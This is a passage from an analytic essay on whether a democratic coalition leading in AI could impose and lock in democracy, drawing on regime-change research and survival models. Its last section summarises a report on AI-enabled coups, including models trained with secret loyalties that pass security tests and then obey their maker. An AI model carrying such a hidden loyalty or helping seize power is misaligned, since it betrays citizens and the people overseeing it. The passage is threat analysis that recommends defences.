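A coalition that failed to persuade an autocracy to reform could try to replace its government. Amodei comes closest to recommending this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He doesn't say how far they should go, and he never proposes installing a new government. But he does think a country with powerful AI might be able to take over another using only surveillance and propaganda, without creating an obvious moment for a nuclear response. He is warning that autocracies could do this, but a coalition with an AI lead would have the same tools.

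In 2018 the commentator Bill Kristol suggested that regime change in China should be an important goal of American foreign policy in the coming decades, according to The National Interest's *The Dangers of Romanticizing Regime Change* (2019).

Some critics of the AI race suspect that overthrowing China's government is already one of its unstated aims. People who want democracies to win may fear that China would conquer them, that other countries would copy a richer and more admired China, or that AI would make the Communist Party impossible to remove. The last fear gives foreigners a reason to race only if they want the party removed. The critics find the fear of conquest unconvincing, because China has a single military base abroad and almost no history of overthrowing distant governments.

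That history is weak evidence of what a much stronger China would do. China has fought India and Vietnam, threatens Taiwan, and until recently lacked the navy to do much farther away. The critics' point about motives is stronger, but someone can want a regime to remain removable without planning to remove it. When Amodei worries that AI-enabled autocracies would be very difficult to overthrow, he may be thinking of Chinese citizens losing the chance to overthrow their own government. Leaders in Beijing can't be sure of that, so such remarks make them less likely to believe any promise to leave them in power.

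### What followed earlier interventions

*Intervention and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs 2006) explains why democracies that intervene abroad so rarely leave democracies behind. A president who has sent troops to another country needs a result that voters at home will accept, such as a government that helps to fight terrorists. Free elections might produce a government that refuses to help, so a friendly autocrat or an election designed to produce a sympathetic winner is safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs therefore expected intervention to do little for democracy and often to damage it. They compared what happened in the target countries with an estimate of what would have happened without intervention, and the results supported this prediction.

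A popular version of the argument, published by the Hoover Institution, covers more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the Second World War. Only one, in Colombia after 1989, led to a stable and complete democracy within ten years, a success rate below 3 percent. This figure understates how often serious attempts to build democracy succeed, because it counts flyovers and advisory missions that had little chance of changing a government and leaves out West Germany and Japan. Even the one success is doubtful, since Colombia already had elected governments before 1989. Stronger evidence against imposing democracy is that neighbouring countries generally made more progress towards democracy over the same ten years.

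*Forging Democracy at Gunpoint* (Pickering and Peceny, 2006) examined interventions by the United States, Britain, France and the United Nations from 1946 to 1996, using yearly changes in each country's Polity score and whether it crossed the usual threshold for a democracy. It found little evidence that intervention by the three governments helped countries democratize. A few countries democratized after hostile American interventions, but too few to support a general conclusion. UN peacekeeping missions sent to support a country had better results. Such missions usually have the consent of the government and often of its opponents, which a coalition imposing democracy would lack.

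The apparent effect of an intervention also depends on when it is measured. Nils Petter Gleditsch and his co-authors studied interventions between 1960 and 1996 and found that those by democracies seemed to promote democratization in the short term, but that the target countries tended to end up as unstable semi-democracies.

### Hard cases and matching

Governments don't choose the countries they invade at random. If they mostly invade poor and divided countries, where democracy would have struggled anyway, intervention will look worse at creating democracies than it is. The invented figures below show how.

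| Countries that became democracies | Invaded | Not invaded |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Rich | 2 of 4 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 4 of 24 (17%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The upper rows show no effect from invasion, although the bottom row suggests that it does great harm. Researchers can correct the bottom row's comparison by matching each invaded country with a similar one that nobody invaded. Here they would use all 20 poor countries in the right-hand column but only four of the 80 rich ones. About four of those 24 would have become democracies, the same number as among the invaded countries.

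*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten 2013) applied this method to seventy cases of foreign-imposed regime change in the twentieth century. In each case, one government removed another country's effective leader by force or coercion, and the target country remained formally independent. On average, the targets became hardly more democratic than similar countries, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than autocratic ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. Being democratic would therefore not guarantee that a coalition could make other countries democratic.

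Interveners sometimes removed a leader and also built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections. Peceny (2014) points out in *Article Review 26* that this institution-building had a strong positive association with democracy in the full data set of 6,618 cases. After matching, the association was significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning chance alone would produce a pattern this strong up to one time in ten. Part of the original association probably came from interveners building institutions in countries that were already promising candidates for democracy. But matching also discards most of the data, which makes a real effect harder to detect, so institution-building may still help.

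Peceny also thinks the definition leaves out some successes. American pressure seems to have made El Salvador more democratic in the 1980s without removing its leader, and several countries became consolidated democracies after UN missions. But the definition also leaves out failed attempts, such as American support for UNITA rebels in Angola. Peceny suspects the omissions would roughly cancel out.

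Matching can't correct for unmeasured differences. For instance, a foreign power might invade because it knows a government is about to collapse, and the collapse might have led to civil war or democracy even without the invasion.

### Why West Germany and Japan succeeded

The strongest evidence for imposing democracy comes from West Germany and Japan, which became stable democracies and American allies after 1945. *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten's policy brief on their results, lists three domestic conditions associated with success: economic development, social and ethnic homogeneity, and earlier experience of democratic government. West Germany and Japan met these conditions much more fully than Afghanistan and Iraq did.

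| Country | Economy at the time | Ethnic or religious divisions | Earlier representative government |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1945 | Industrial, though badly damaged | Minor | Democratic republic from 1919 to 1933 |
| Japan, 1945 | Industrial, though badly damaged | Minor | Party governments until 1932, and votes for all adult men from 1925 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Among the poorest in the world | Deep | A few years of elected parliaments in the 1960s and early 1970s |
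| Iraq, 2003 | Dependent on oil, and weakened by war and sanctions | Deep | A parliament under the monarchy until 1958, with managed elections |

The occupiers of West Germany and Japan could also rely on experienced local politicians and existing organisations. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. The Americans governed Japan largely through Japanese ministries. In Iraq, by contrast, the occupation authority dissolved the army within weeks, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without jobs. Fighting between Sunnis and Shias later made it much harder to share power.

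A longer occupation would not necessarily have made up for these disadvantages. Pei and Kasper (2003) list eight American ground interventions in six Latin American and Caribbean countries before the Second World War, and none led to democracy. American troops were in Nicaragua for most of the period from 1909 to 1927, while the occupation of Japan lasted less than seven years.

American troops also helped restore democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1944 and 1945. Downes and Monten treat these countries separately because they had been democracies until Germany occupied them, so their recovery is little evidence about creating a democracy where none existed. Panama is partly similar, since the United States invaded in 1989 and installed Guillermo Endara, who had apparently won an election that year before the regime annulled it.

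According to Downes and Monten, weak and poor countries are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democracies afterwards. China would be harder to overthrow, but it would be a better prospect than Afghanistan in two respects, because it is industrialized and more than 90 percent of its people are Han Chinese. However, it has little experience of national representative government, since the president dissolved the parliament elected in 1912 and 1913 within about a year. China also has nuclear weapons and 1.4 billion people, so trying to overthrow its government in order to repeat the success in Germany could cause a catastrophe.

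### A leader with two masters

A leader installed by a foreign government usually faces demands from both that government and the public. Obeying the foreign government may provoke a rebellion, but following public opinion may lead that government to withdraw its support or look for a replacement. Installed leaders often lack a broad following, which gives them a strong reason to avoid free elections.

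Guatemala shows how this can go wrong. After a US-backed coup in 1954, leaders with American support reversed a land reform that had given peasants land taken from large owners, including the American company United Fruit. A later president, Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, angered many army officers by letting the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country for the Bay of Pigs invasion. As Alexander Downes explains in *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay excerpted by the history site Bunk, both decisions suited Washington and contributed to a rebellion in November 1960. The civil war that followed lasted more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people.

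West German and Japanese leaders also had to satisfy both their voters and the United States, but the two disagreed less. Voters in both countries wanted economic recovery and had reason to fear the Soviet Union, and the United States offered aid and protection. Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's leader with American support in 2001, was in a much worse position. American forces wanted to raid houses at night to catch insurgents, but many Afghans hated the raids. Karzai spent years demanding an end to them while depending on American forces to keep the Taliban out.

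In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes tested this explanation on about 120 regime changes between 1816 and 2008. He had reported in his earlier essay that more than 40 percent of target countries had a civil war within ten years of a regime change. In the book, he found that regime change made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, especially when interveners replaced only the leader. Another cause of civil war was the collapse of the defeated army, whose soldiers might escape and keep fighting. Vietnam, for example, invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge, but many Khmer Rouge fighters reached the jungle near the Thai border and fought on for a decade.

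In a short review of the book, Ray objects to some of Downes's control variables. A statistical model shouldn't control for something through which regime change has its effect. If invasion causes civil war by breaking up the army, comparing only countries whose armies broke up would hide part of the effect. This error would often make regime change look less harmful than it is, so the objection doesn't necessarily weaken Downes's conclusion.

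The democratic peace does not cover civil wars, but Downes's results on conflict between states still count against the universal peace argument. Regime change did not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely, even though interveners usually install a friendly government to reduce that danger.

### Covert regime change

Amodei's phrase about intelligence services suggests covert operations more than invasion. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, identified 64 covert and six open American attempts to change a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods included assassination, support for coups, arms for dissidents and help for election candidates. The covert attempts replaced the targeted leader in 39 percent of cases.

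The United States was most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and American allies. Ryan Grauer notes in his review in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) that these were probably not the most serious threats the United States faced. They are also the wrong targets for a policy of spreading democracy, since they were already democracies.

Even successful operations seem to have brought few benefits. Over the next ten years, the new governments were about as likely to have a militarized dispute with the United States as governments it had left alone, and they were no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations. Governments that survived an attempt became considerably more likely to have such a dispute. The target countries, especially those where the attempt failed, were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing. Some of this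 may be because the United States picked countries that were already more prone to these problems, but that can't explain why so many operations failed to remove the leader.

O'Rourke argues that governments choose covert action after weighing its costs, risks and likely benefits. Grauer finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that the method usually failed yet remained in use for forty years. Rovner suggests that leaders may accept a low chance of success if they expect to escape blame. AI could make that temptation stronger, because a campaign of hacking and fake accounts would be cheap and easy to deny. But someone would still have to take power if the campaign succeeded. O'Rourke treats a plausible domestic alternative as a requirement for even attempting regime change, and the Chinese Communist Party has left no organized opposition that could govern China.

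### What AI could change

The most obvious change is in the number of soldiers. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgencies recommended at least 20 troops or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Iraq that meant about 500,000, roughly three times as many foreign troops as it usually had. For China it would mean

$$1.4 \text{ billion} \times \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 28 \text{ million}$$

which no coalition could send. Amodei imagines swarms of millions or even billions of armed drones under the control of powerful AI, which could make an occupation of this size possible.

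AI could also reduce the occupiers' casualties and costs. According to Downes and Monten, the Iraq War, which American leaders defended partly by appealing to the democratic peace, killed about 4,500 American soldiers and, by conservative estimates, over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. They put the cost at more than $4.5 trillion, including interest and long-term medical care. A coalition that lost machines instead of soldiers could stay longer, and might have the patience to build courts and parties before leaving. But it would also find wars easier to start. Gleditsch and his co-authors warned that quick military successes might encourage more interventions until the harm became visible.

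AI might be most useful in administration. Occupiers often know little about local politics and can't speak the language. An AI that could talk to everyone, track where aid money went, and keep hospitals and power stations running would remove some common causes of failure. Good government can create loyalty over time, as it did in West Germany, where support for democracy grew during the economic boom of the 1950s and 1960s.

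None of this removes the conflict between the two masters, and it could even make the conflict worse, because a leader protected by foreign drones would no longer need the army's loyalty or a deal with the opposition. The government might hold regular elections for decades without becoming a democracy. A good test would be whether a newly elected government could leave the coalition, close its bases and buy Chinese AI instead. If the coalition would prevent that, as Bueno de Mesquita and Downs give good reason to expect, voters would not be choosing policy on the questions that mattered most to the coalition.

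An occupier might prevent a civil war by using AI to read everyone's messages and find insurgents. But Amodei says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. His statement about domestic use doesn't cover people under foreign occupation, but they would have little reason to accept such methods as a way of introducing democracy.

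### Whether a people must win its own freedom

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against imposing free government from outside. Mill thought free institutions survive only if enough people care about them to take risks for them, and that people develop this commitment mainly by fighting for their freedom. He argued that if they can't overthrow a domestic tyrant, the freedom foreigners give them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent". Either they will lose it once the foreigners leave, or the foreigners will have to stay and rule them.

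Mill made an exception for people under foreign rule or facing a tyrant who had foreign help, because their defeat might show only that the foreigners were stronger. He thought Britain would have been justified in stopping Russia from helping Austria crush the Hungarian revolution in 1849. Mill, who had spent most of his career at the East India Company's headquarters in London, also excluded peoples he called barbarous from the principle, which allowed him to defend British rule in India. Few people would defend that exclusion today, and it shows how easily a powerful country can decide that a principle doesn't protect others.

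The philosopher Michael Walzer developed the argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), with more emphasis on rights than on Mill's prediction. For Walzer, self-determination is a people's right to try to become free by its own efforts, even though it may fail. He argued that foreigners should usually presume that even a bad government belongs to its people's own political life. He allowed intervention to help a nation seeking independence, to balance another foreign intervention, or to stop massacre or enslavement, but not to overthrow an ordinary dictatorship. He accepted the Allied occupation of Germany because it followed a war against Nazi aggression, but he opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq and denied that regime change alone could justify starting a war.

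In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), Walzer imagined a chemical that Sweden could put in Algeria's water supply to turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, with no sense of having lost anything. Nobody would die, and the citizens would be loyal to their new democracy. Walzer still thought it would be wrong, because Algerians would lose the chance to shape their own politics. Amodei now fears that AI propaganda could have a similar effect by essentially brainwashing most people into any ideology. A coalition with such a tool could produce the loyalty that occupations usually lack. The practical objections would then no longer apply, so people who think the coalition shouldn't use the tool would need an objection like Walzer's.

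In a reply to Walzer that same year, the philosopher David Luban argued that a people may fail to rebel because its government has tanks and secret police. He wrote that a repressive government may fit its people only as the sole of a boot fits a human face. This is a powerful reply, and AI makes it stronger. Mill's test assumes that enough people with enough courage can win. If an AI system can find every organizer before the first meeting, we can't tell from a failed revolution how much people want to be free.

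Luban's reply is stronger against Mill's moral conclusion than against his prediction, because people may deserve help and still be unable to keep a democracy that foreigners create for them. Studies of regime change mostly support Mill on this point, although West Germany and Japan are exceptions. Kant also rejected forcible interference in another state's constitution.

Mill's exception, which permits intervention against tyrants who have foreign help, may be more useful to an AI coalition than any general right to impose democracy. If a ruler stays in power with surveillance systems and technicians from China, the coalition could argue that disabling those systems, or giving the opposition tools to evade them, only restores the balance. Local people would still have to win the struggle themselves. The exception would not cover China, whose government makes its own surveillance systems.

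## How long imposed democracies last

By the best available estimate, about 40 percent of imposed democracies were still democracies after 50 years. That is somewhat better than John Stuart Mill's prediction that people who owed their freedom to foreigners would not keep it for long. But the survival rate is far too low for universal peace, which requires practically all imposed democracies to last.

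### Survival rates

An average lifespan would be a poor measure of how long democracies last, because many of them haven't ended. West Germany's democracy dates from 1949 and continues in united Germany, so nobody knows its final length. Leaving it out, or treating 2026 as the year it ended, would make imposed democracies look more fragile than they are. Survival analysis avoids both errors by counting such a democracy as surviving for as long as researchers have observed it, without assuming that it ended then.

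The central quantity is the hazard, the chance that a democracy that has lasted until a given year breaks down in that year. Suppose researchers follow ten democracies. One breaks down in the first year, a hazard of 10 percent. The data on another stop there, which leaves eight. One of the eight breaks down in the second year, a hazard of 12.5 percent. The estimated chance of surviving both years is

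$$0.9 \times 0.875 \approx 0.79$$

Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig studied the survival of imposed democracies in *The History of Imposed Democracy and the Future of Iraq and Afghanistan* (2008). According to Darby's summary for E-International Relations, 30 percent failed within ten years and another 30 percent over the next 40 years. An earlier draft covered 41 cases over about 200 years. In *Lessons in Forced Democracy* (2007), a newspaper report on that draft, Shankar Vedantam wrote that three-quarters of weak democracies, which held elections but lacked solid civic institutions, failed within 30 years and 90 percent within 60.

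If *S* is the share still standing, the average annual hazard over *n* years is

$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{S_{\text{end}}}{S_{\text{start}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

| Imposed democracies | Years | Share standing at start and end | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1–10 | 100% to 70% | 3.5% |
| All | 11–50 | 70% to 40% | 1.4% |
| Weak | 1–30 | 100% to 25% | 4.5% |
| Weak | 31–60 | 25% to 10% | 3.0% |

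Greig told Vedantam that the weak democracies' "trajectory of failure deepens" with time. The total number of failures keeps growing, but the annual failure rate falls. Strong democracies that lasted beyond 20 or 30 years seemed to survive indefinitely.

The average hazard can fall as democracies age even if no individual democracy becomes safer. Suppose half of all new democracies have a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year, and the other half never break down. The average hazard starts at 2.5 percent. After 30 years only about a fifth of the fragile ones are left, so the average has dropped to 0.9 percent, although no country has become safer. If age does strengthen democracies, a coalition could protect each new one for a few decades and then leave. If the fragile ones just fail first, the coalition would have to choose its targets better or build stronger institutions.

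Researchers at the Center for Global Development studied young democracies of all kinds and found no age at which they became safe from failure. Thailand's democracy, for example, failed in 2006 after 14 years. Of the democracies in the study that failed, 84 percent did so within ten years, whereas about half of the imposed democracies that failed within 50 years had failed by then. This doesn't show that imposed democracies fail more slowly, because many of the democracies in the study were too young to have failed late.

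### Ethnic division, wealth and institutions

According to Darby, about 90 percent of imposed democracies with culturally homogeneous populations lasted ten years, but only 50 percent of those with deep ethnic divisions did. The figures for religion were 84 and 60 percent. Enterline and Greig argued that wealth can offset such divisions, because a richer government can afford compromises and give each group more reason to pursue its disputes through politics.

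How income is divided may matter more than diversity itself. Christian Houle argues in *Ethnic Inequality and the Dismantling of Democracy* that inequality between ethnic groups threatens democracy most when incomes within each group are fairly equal. If nearly everyone in one group owns land and nearly everyone in another works on it, every election is a contest between the two groups over land. Some voters have a reason to support the other group's party if both groups include landowners and labourers. This may partly explain India, which Enterline and Greig called a large exception to their findings because it became a strong democracy despite its many divisions.

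Strong institutions at the start also helped. Darby's examples are Botswana and the Gambia, where early civil rights gave the government's opponents a legal way to dissent. Botswana is still a democracy, but soldiers overthrew the Gambia's elected government in 1994, the last year in the data and 29 years after independence.

Former colonies are a questionable part of the sample. In *Lessons in imposed democracy* (2007), Steve Muhlberger objected that Canada and New Zealand, which Enterline and Greig included, democratized mainly because of their own politics. Removing these two durable democracies would slightly lower the survival rate. India's democracy also owed much to a mass movement against British rule. An AI coalition that overthrew a hostile government would be more like the Allies in 1945, and there are too few such cases to give a reliable survival rate.

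Enterline and Greig found that imposed democracies did better when the occupiers sent large forces early and made clear they would stay for years. But their 2008 paper, *Perfect Storms?*, which examined 94 imposed governments of every type, found more political instability where the foreign power was still present. Occupiers probably stay longest where there is most trouble, though, and a democracy can survive a good deal of unrest. The paper also found more instability where democratic institutions existed alongside ethnic and religious divisions. Power-sharing may help in such places. *Safeguarding Democracy*, by Graham, Miller and Strøm, found that measures such as ethnic quotas helped democracies survive, but only after a civil conflict.

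Foreign governments may also have to defend elections long after their troops leave. The United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, and Joaquín Balaguer won a clean election the next year. As Pei and Kasper recount, he won again in 1970 and 1974 by intimidating his opponents, and democratization resumed only when Washington pressured him in 1978. In Haiti, power passed peacefully from one elected president to another in 1996, but supporters of the former president rigged legislative elections the following year. Pei and Kasper conclude that lasting success depends on whether Washington is willing to enforce fair elections.

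### Effects on neighbours and former enemies

In 2003 American policymakers hoped that a democratic Iraq would bring peace, democracy and prosperity to the Middle East. *Beacons of Hope?* (Enterline and Greig, 2005) tested this idea on states around the world in the twentieth century. It distinguished "bright beacons", imposed governments that were fully democratic, from "dim beacons", which were only weakly democratic.

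| Effect on the region | Bright beacons | Dim beacons |
|---|---|---|
| War between states | Less | More |
| Democratization | No increase | Less |
| Prosperity | More | Less |

The results for democratization are the most damaging to the universal peace argument. A coalition that imposed a democracy couldn't count on neighbouring countries to democratize, even if the new democracy succeeded, and a weak one might set them back. The result for war is more encouraging, but it may reflect where the successful democracies were. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and they grew richer alongside neighbours that had it too. Some of the causation may also run the other way, with a peaceful region helping an imposed democracy become strong.

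Peace between former enemies seems to last longer when the war ends with one side replacing the other's government. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) found this pattern after ceasefires in wars between states from 1914 to 2001. The effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet, but not if it was a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. Replacing the government was also more reliable than sending peacekeepers, according to E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*.

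This appears to contradict Alexander Downes's finding that regime change did not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke made a similar case in a 2016 article, which they debated with Ruolin Su in *Correspondence* (2017). But Lo and his colleagues looked only at states that had just fought each other. A defeated government that stays in power may want revenge, so replacing it can do more good than replacing a government that was never at war with the intervener. Their result is therefore relevant after a war, but it gives a coalition little reason to start one.

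### Why durability matters so much

Suppose that a share *a* of the world's autocracies becomes democratic each year, and a share *b* of its democracies breaks down. If *D* is the share of countries that are democracies, then

$$D_{t+1} = (1-b)D_t + a(1-D_t)$$

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, so that *a*(1 − *D*) = *bD*. This gives a long-run share of

$$D^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If *a* is 2 percent and *b* is 1 percent, 67 percent of countries are democracies in the long run. To reach 99 percent with the same *a*, *b* would have to fall to about 0.02 percent, or one breakdown in roughly 5,000 years of democratic government.

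Even a coalition with enormous leverage could fall short if democracies kept breaking down, because faster democratization can't easily make up for the losses. If 1 percent of democracies broke down each year (*b*), a 99 percent democratic share would require 99 percent of autocracies to become democracies each year (*a*).

| Annual breakdown rate | Where the rate comes from | Long-run democratic share if *a* is 2% |
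|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Weak imposed democracies, first 30 years | 31% |
| 3.5% | All imposed democracies, first ten years | 36% |
| 1.4% | All imposed democracies, years 11 to 50 | 59% |
| 1% | Illustration | 67% |
| 0.02% | Rate needed | 99% |

Even 1 percent is optimistic by Cold War standards. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (Przeworski et al., 1996) counted 50 transitions to democracy and 40 to dictatorship in 4,318 country-years between 1950 and 1990. If between a third and a half of those country-years were democratic, *a* was about 1.7 to 2.3 percent and *b* was about 1.9 to 2.8 percent.

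Richer democracies and those with a longer democratic history are much more likely to survive, and Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found both associations robust. A world of rich, long-established democracies might therefore have a far lower breakdown rate than any in the upper part of the table. But nobody could confirm a rate as low as 0.02 percent a year from experience. Even with no breakdowns, ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 15,000 years of democratic government, or 84 years if all 179 countries in V-Dem's count were democracies.

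Even if each of the 179 countries independently had a 99 percent chance of being a democracy at a given time, the chance that all of them were democracies at that time would be only about 17 percent.

Progress would also be slow. With *a* at 2 percent and *b* at 0.02 percent, the share would take about 190 years to rise from today's 49 percent to 98 percent. The model is crude, because real rates vary between countries and change over time. Some of its simplifications make universal democracy look easier to reach than it is, since the last autocracies would probably be the hardest to change and democracies tend to fail in groups, as they did between the world wars.

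### Whether AI could make democracy permanent

The universal peace argument requires a breakdown rate about fifty times lower than 1 percent, and AI might make that rate achievable. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. One goal they mention is ensuring that future decisions are made democratically.

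Such an institution would first have to preserve its goal. An AI that had learned in detail what a constitution's writers intended could tell later judges what those writers would have thought about new technologies. Keeping exact copies of the AI in many places would protect it from accidents. AI systems would do the work that governments now give to soldiers and officials, who sometimes change sides. Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power to stop anyone from building a rival.

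An AI's values might still shift as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting systems from an original copy and having many of them vote on difficult decisions. If three systems each had a 1 percent chance of making the wrong judgment, and their errors were independent, the chance that a majority would be wrong would be

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03 percent. With five systems it would be about 0.001 percent. But errors are often not independent. If all the systems had the same flaw in their training, they could all make the same mistake, and voting would not help.

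Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure about keeping AI aligned with a goal than about storing the goal, and they argue only that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely. Before their work appeared, Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, partly because no in-depth technical report supported it (*Weak point in “most important century”*). *AGI and Lock-in* provided that report, but its argument is about future technology, and nobody has tested such an institution. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) included AI-enforced institutions among the ways decisions made this century could have permanent effects.

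Even if the technology worked, it would be better at preserving worldwide democracy than at creating it. The institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe would need the agreement of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. That majority would almost certainly have to include China, whose government has no reason to agree to its own replacement.

Autocrats could use the same technology, which would reduce *a* as well as *b*. If both fell to a hundredth of their illustrative values, the long-run democratic share would still be 67 percent, but the world would take about 2,300 years to get halfway there. If both fell to zero today, the share would stay at 49 percent. AI lock-in therefore helps the universal peace argument only if democracies get it and autocracies don't, or if it arrives after the autocracies have gone.

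### A guarantee that voters could not undo

Preventing coups would stop only some democratic breakdowns. Treisman classified by cause 195 cases in which a country stopped counting as a democracy in Polity's data or as "free" in the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights. Coups caused 44 percent of the breakdowns in Polity's data, and elected leaders who undermined democracy from office caused 49 percent. In Freedom House's data, which begin in 1972, elected leaders caused 76 percent.

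A coup is easy to recognize, but elected leaders often dismantle democracy through laws, appointments and emergency powers that can also have legitimate uses. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament repeatedly extended its own term during the Second World War. An AI that insisted on an election every five years would have prevented these extensions, but allowing exceptions for emergencies would give an aspiring autocrat a reason to declare one.

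Reducing *b* from 1 percent to 0.02 percent means preventing 98 percent of breakdowns. Suppose the world's democracies make 1,000 changes to their institutions each year, of which ten are serious steps towards autocracy. An AI guarantor that correctly judged 98 percent of the dangerous changes and 98 percent of the rest would block nearly all of the ten, but it would also block about 20 harmless or useful changes, which would be about two-thirds of everything it blocked. A more lenient guarantor would block fewer of these but let more democracies fail.

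Some mistakes could last a very long time. Switzerland's male voters rejected women's suffrage in national elections in 1959 and accepted it in 1971. A guarantor that preserved democracy as the founders of modern Switzerland understood it in 1848 might have permanently kept women from voting.

The usual reply is that constitutions already prevent majorities from changing some things. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. India's Supreme Court has held since 1973 that Parliament may not destroy the constitution's basic structure. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that freedom does not include the right to sell oneself into slavery, and voters who abolished elections would give up the freedom of later generations as well as their own.

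This is a good defense of entrenching democracy in principle, but people enforce today's constitutions. Judges retire, their successors interpret the text differently, and officials can refuse to carry out a ruling that almost everyone thinks is wrong. The Basic Law even provides for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt. An AI guarantor that never retired and controlled the police would remove these ways of correcting a mistake, which is largely why it would be more reliable than a court.

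A guarantor could instead protect only the procedure. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist everything except "a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting". An AI could make sure elections took place, officials counted the votes honestly and losers left office, while leaving everything else to voters. For constitutional changes, it could enforce a rule like Sweden's, under which parliament must approve an amendment twice, with an election in between. A leader with a large majority could still weaken the courts and media before the second vote, so this would probably lower the breakdown rate, but not to 0.02 percent.

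AI could also help by refusing to take part in a coup. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. Such refusals would leave voters free to change their institutions, but they would work only if the plotters couldn't use another model.

Democracy can also persist because people keep choosing it. One definition in *What is lock-in?* requires only that something will very probably last for a very long time. By that definition, a country could lock in democracy even if its voters remained free to abolish it, as long as they almost never wanted to. AI might encourage such support by making people richer. But it could also leave them with fewer disagreements, and elections might then continue for centuries among voters whose opinions had largely stopped changing. *The Lock-in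 Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, suggests that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them back and then learn from the result. It reports sustained drops in the diversity of ChatGPT conversations after new models were released, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

A new democracy would probably have to get its guarantor from the coalition. If the coalition could rewrite the guarantor's instructions, a foreign power would have the final say over the country's constitution. Letting the new government rewrite them would allow an elected leader to switch the protection off. The safest arrangement might require the coalition, the government and the country's voters to agree on any change, but the coalition could then veto any change that voters wanted.

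## Whether the leading democracies would stay democratic

The universal peace argument assumes that the states leading in AI remain democracies and keep control of the AI. If the United States became an autocracy, only 86 of the world's 3,741 pairs of democracies would then include an autocracy. But those 86 would include the United States paired with each of its democratic allies, and an autocratic government would control the coalition's most powerful technology.

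### Coups without collaborators

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Yoon's plan depended on people who could refuse to carry it out, and the commander did not follow the order. Within hours, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law.

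*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. As AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, a head of state could have it built to put his or her orders above all else, including the law. Someone who controls an AI company's training process could instead give its systems a secret loyalty. For example, a military robot might pass every security test and then follow its maker's orders on the day of the coup. A few executives or officials could also keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to build up power before outsiders knew what they had.

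Suppose a coup needs 50 people to cooperate, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and any refusal stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

or about half a percent. If AI reduces the number to three, it is 73 percent. A million copies of one AI model might count as only one more person, because they have the same training and would probably all obey or all refuse. This could also protect democracy, if developers could train a model to refuse reliably.

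Human refusal is less dependable than the example suggests. Officers often wait to see which side is winning, and about half of the 457 coup attempts that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. An elected leader could also take power gradually, without a sudden coup. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, published by the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson points out that officials who receive a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance can delay it and question its legality. A leader who replaced these officials with obedient AI could remove this restraint one department at a time.

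Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies write and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best models with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a single secret loyalty could not compromise all of those systems.

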